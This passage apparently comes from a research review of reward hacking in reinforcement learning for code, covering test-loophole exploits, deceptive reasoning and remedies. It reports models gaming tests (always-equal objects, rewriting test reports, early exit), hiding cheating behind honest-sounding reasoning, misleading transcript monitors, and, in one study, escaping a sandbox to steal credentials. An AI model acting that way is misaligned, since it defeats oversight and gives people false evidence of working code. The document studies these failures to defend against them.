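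In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its production training environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on competition problems with a variant of GRPO, rewarded them for passing the tests, and left three loopholes open. A program could define an object that equals everything, change how the test framework reports results, or exit with code 0 before any assertion ran. The last loophole also let incorrect GenProg patches pass.

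All four models learned to use the loopholes under most training settings when the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. In a second experiment, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in this experiment, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials in one evaluation, but its overall misalignment score was 12.8%, and most other models scored lower. When trained with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Honest-sounding reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model did not intend to cheat.

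In a larger experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to obtain an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. The trained model showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader in its reasoning, and it appeared well behaved when no grader was evident. Together, these behaviors are better evidence of something like intent than any patch could be.

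Reinforcement learning does not always lead to cheating, however. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly or not at all under many variations of reinforcement learning, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. A model probably has to find an exploit by chance, or already know of it, before training can reinforce its use.

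*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, found that optimizing any single automated measure of quality, not just tests, invites gaming. Some fixes passed a code analyser but not human review, and some trained models produced trivial code. Passing scores have also become less informative, since the leading system was at 97% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026.

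The training experiments gave undeserved rewards to whole programs. Golechha and colleagues varied the prompt, the prior training and the penalty for drift, but did not vary which part of a program received credit. The link from misplaced blame to deceptive repair is therefore inferred from how the updates work. A direct test would train three models on the same tasks, tests and rewards: one with equal weight on every part of the program, one with accurate blame and one with blame on the crashing line. It would then count the suppressed errors, special cases and edited tests that each model produces.

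### Remedies and their limits

#### Protecting the tests

Hiding the tests from models reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored the lost performance and stopped models from editing tests, but it did not stop them from writing special cases or redefining equality.

Hidden tests protect less against overfitting in training than in a single attempt, because the reward still depends on them. A policy that receives only its score can gradually learn to produce whatever those tests accept, much as the students overfitted to tests they had never read.

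Instructions can also reduce cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests lowered its cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same instruction. An explicit option to hand the task to a human lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In reinforcement learning, the reward would also have to favour reporting a bad test, because training will discourage reports if they score 0 and cheating scores 1.

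#### Stronger test suites

Adding a test with the input `[5]` would reject the version of the subsequence function that fills `dp` with zeros. Smith and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale, where patches were better when the test suite covered more of the program's behaviour. The origin of the tests mattered too. Patches made with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches made with the generated tests did on the instructor's.

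Stronger tests can reject bad repairs without leading to good ones. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with tests that exposed its incorrect patches, it produced no patches. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), GenProg, RSRepair and AE could not produce the correct patches that two later systems found for the same defects. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reached a similar result on 224 Defects4J bugs, where generated tests changed the patches but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones.

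A language model's search space includes almost any program, but the model learns nothing from a problem if every sample in the group fails the test suite, because every sample then has an advantage of zero.

#### Withholding localized credit

If the evidence for an attribution is weak, training can return to uniform weights. In the calculation with three versions of the last line, this changes the gradient for the silent version from +0.06 back to −0.06. For missing code, it restores the balance between passing and failing programs, so correct lines are no longer penalized overall. For passing patches, all the edits would get equal credit unless a separate check had shown which of them mattered.

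Uniform weights still reinforce a program that earned a reward it should not have. Suppose a passing program has an advantage of +0.25 and 120 tokens, 20 of which form a special case for one test. An attributor that credits only the special case gives each of those 20 tokens +1.5. Withholding localized credit and using uniform weights instead lowers this to +0.25, which still reinforces the cheat.

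Training has to detect cheating to stop rewarding it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where a convincing explanation could mislead them. Training with such a monitor would still reward any cheating it misses.

Some special cases are easier to expose by running the program again on a slightly different input. Changing [1, 3, 3, 5] to [1, 3, 3, 6] keeps the numbers in the same relative order, so the length of the longest increasing subsequence must stay the same. The function with the special case returns 3 for the first list and 4 for the second, so this check would catch the deceptive repair without a reference solution. It would miss the wrong repair, which fills `dp` with zeros and returns 3 for both lists.
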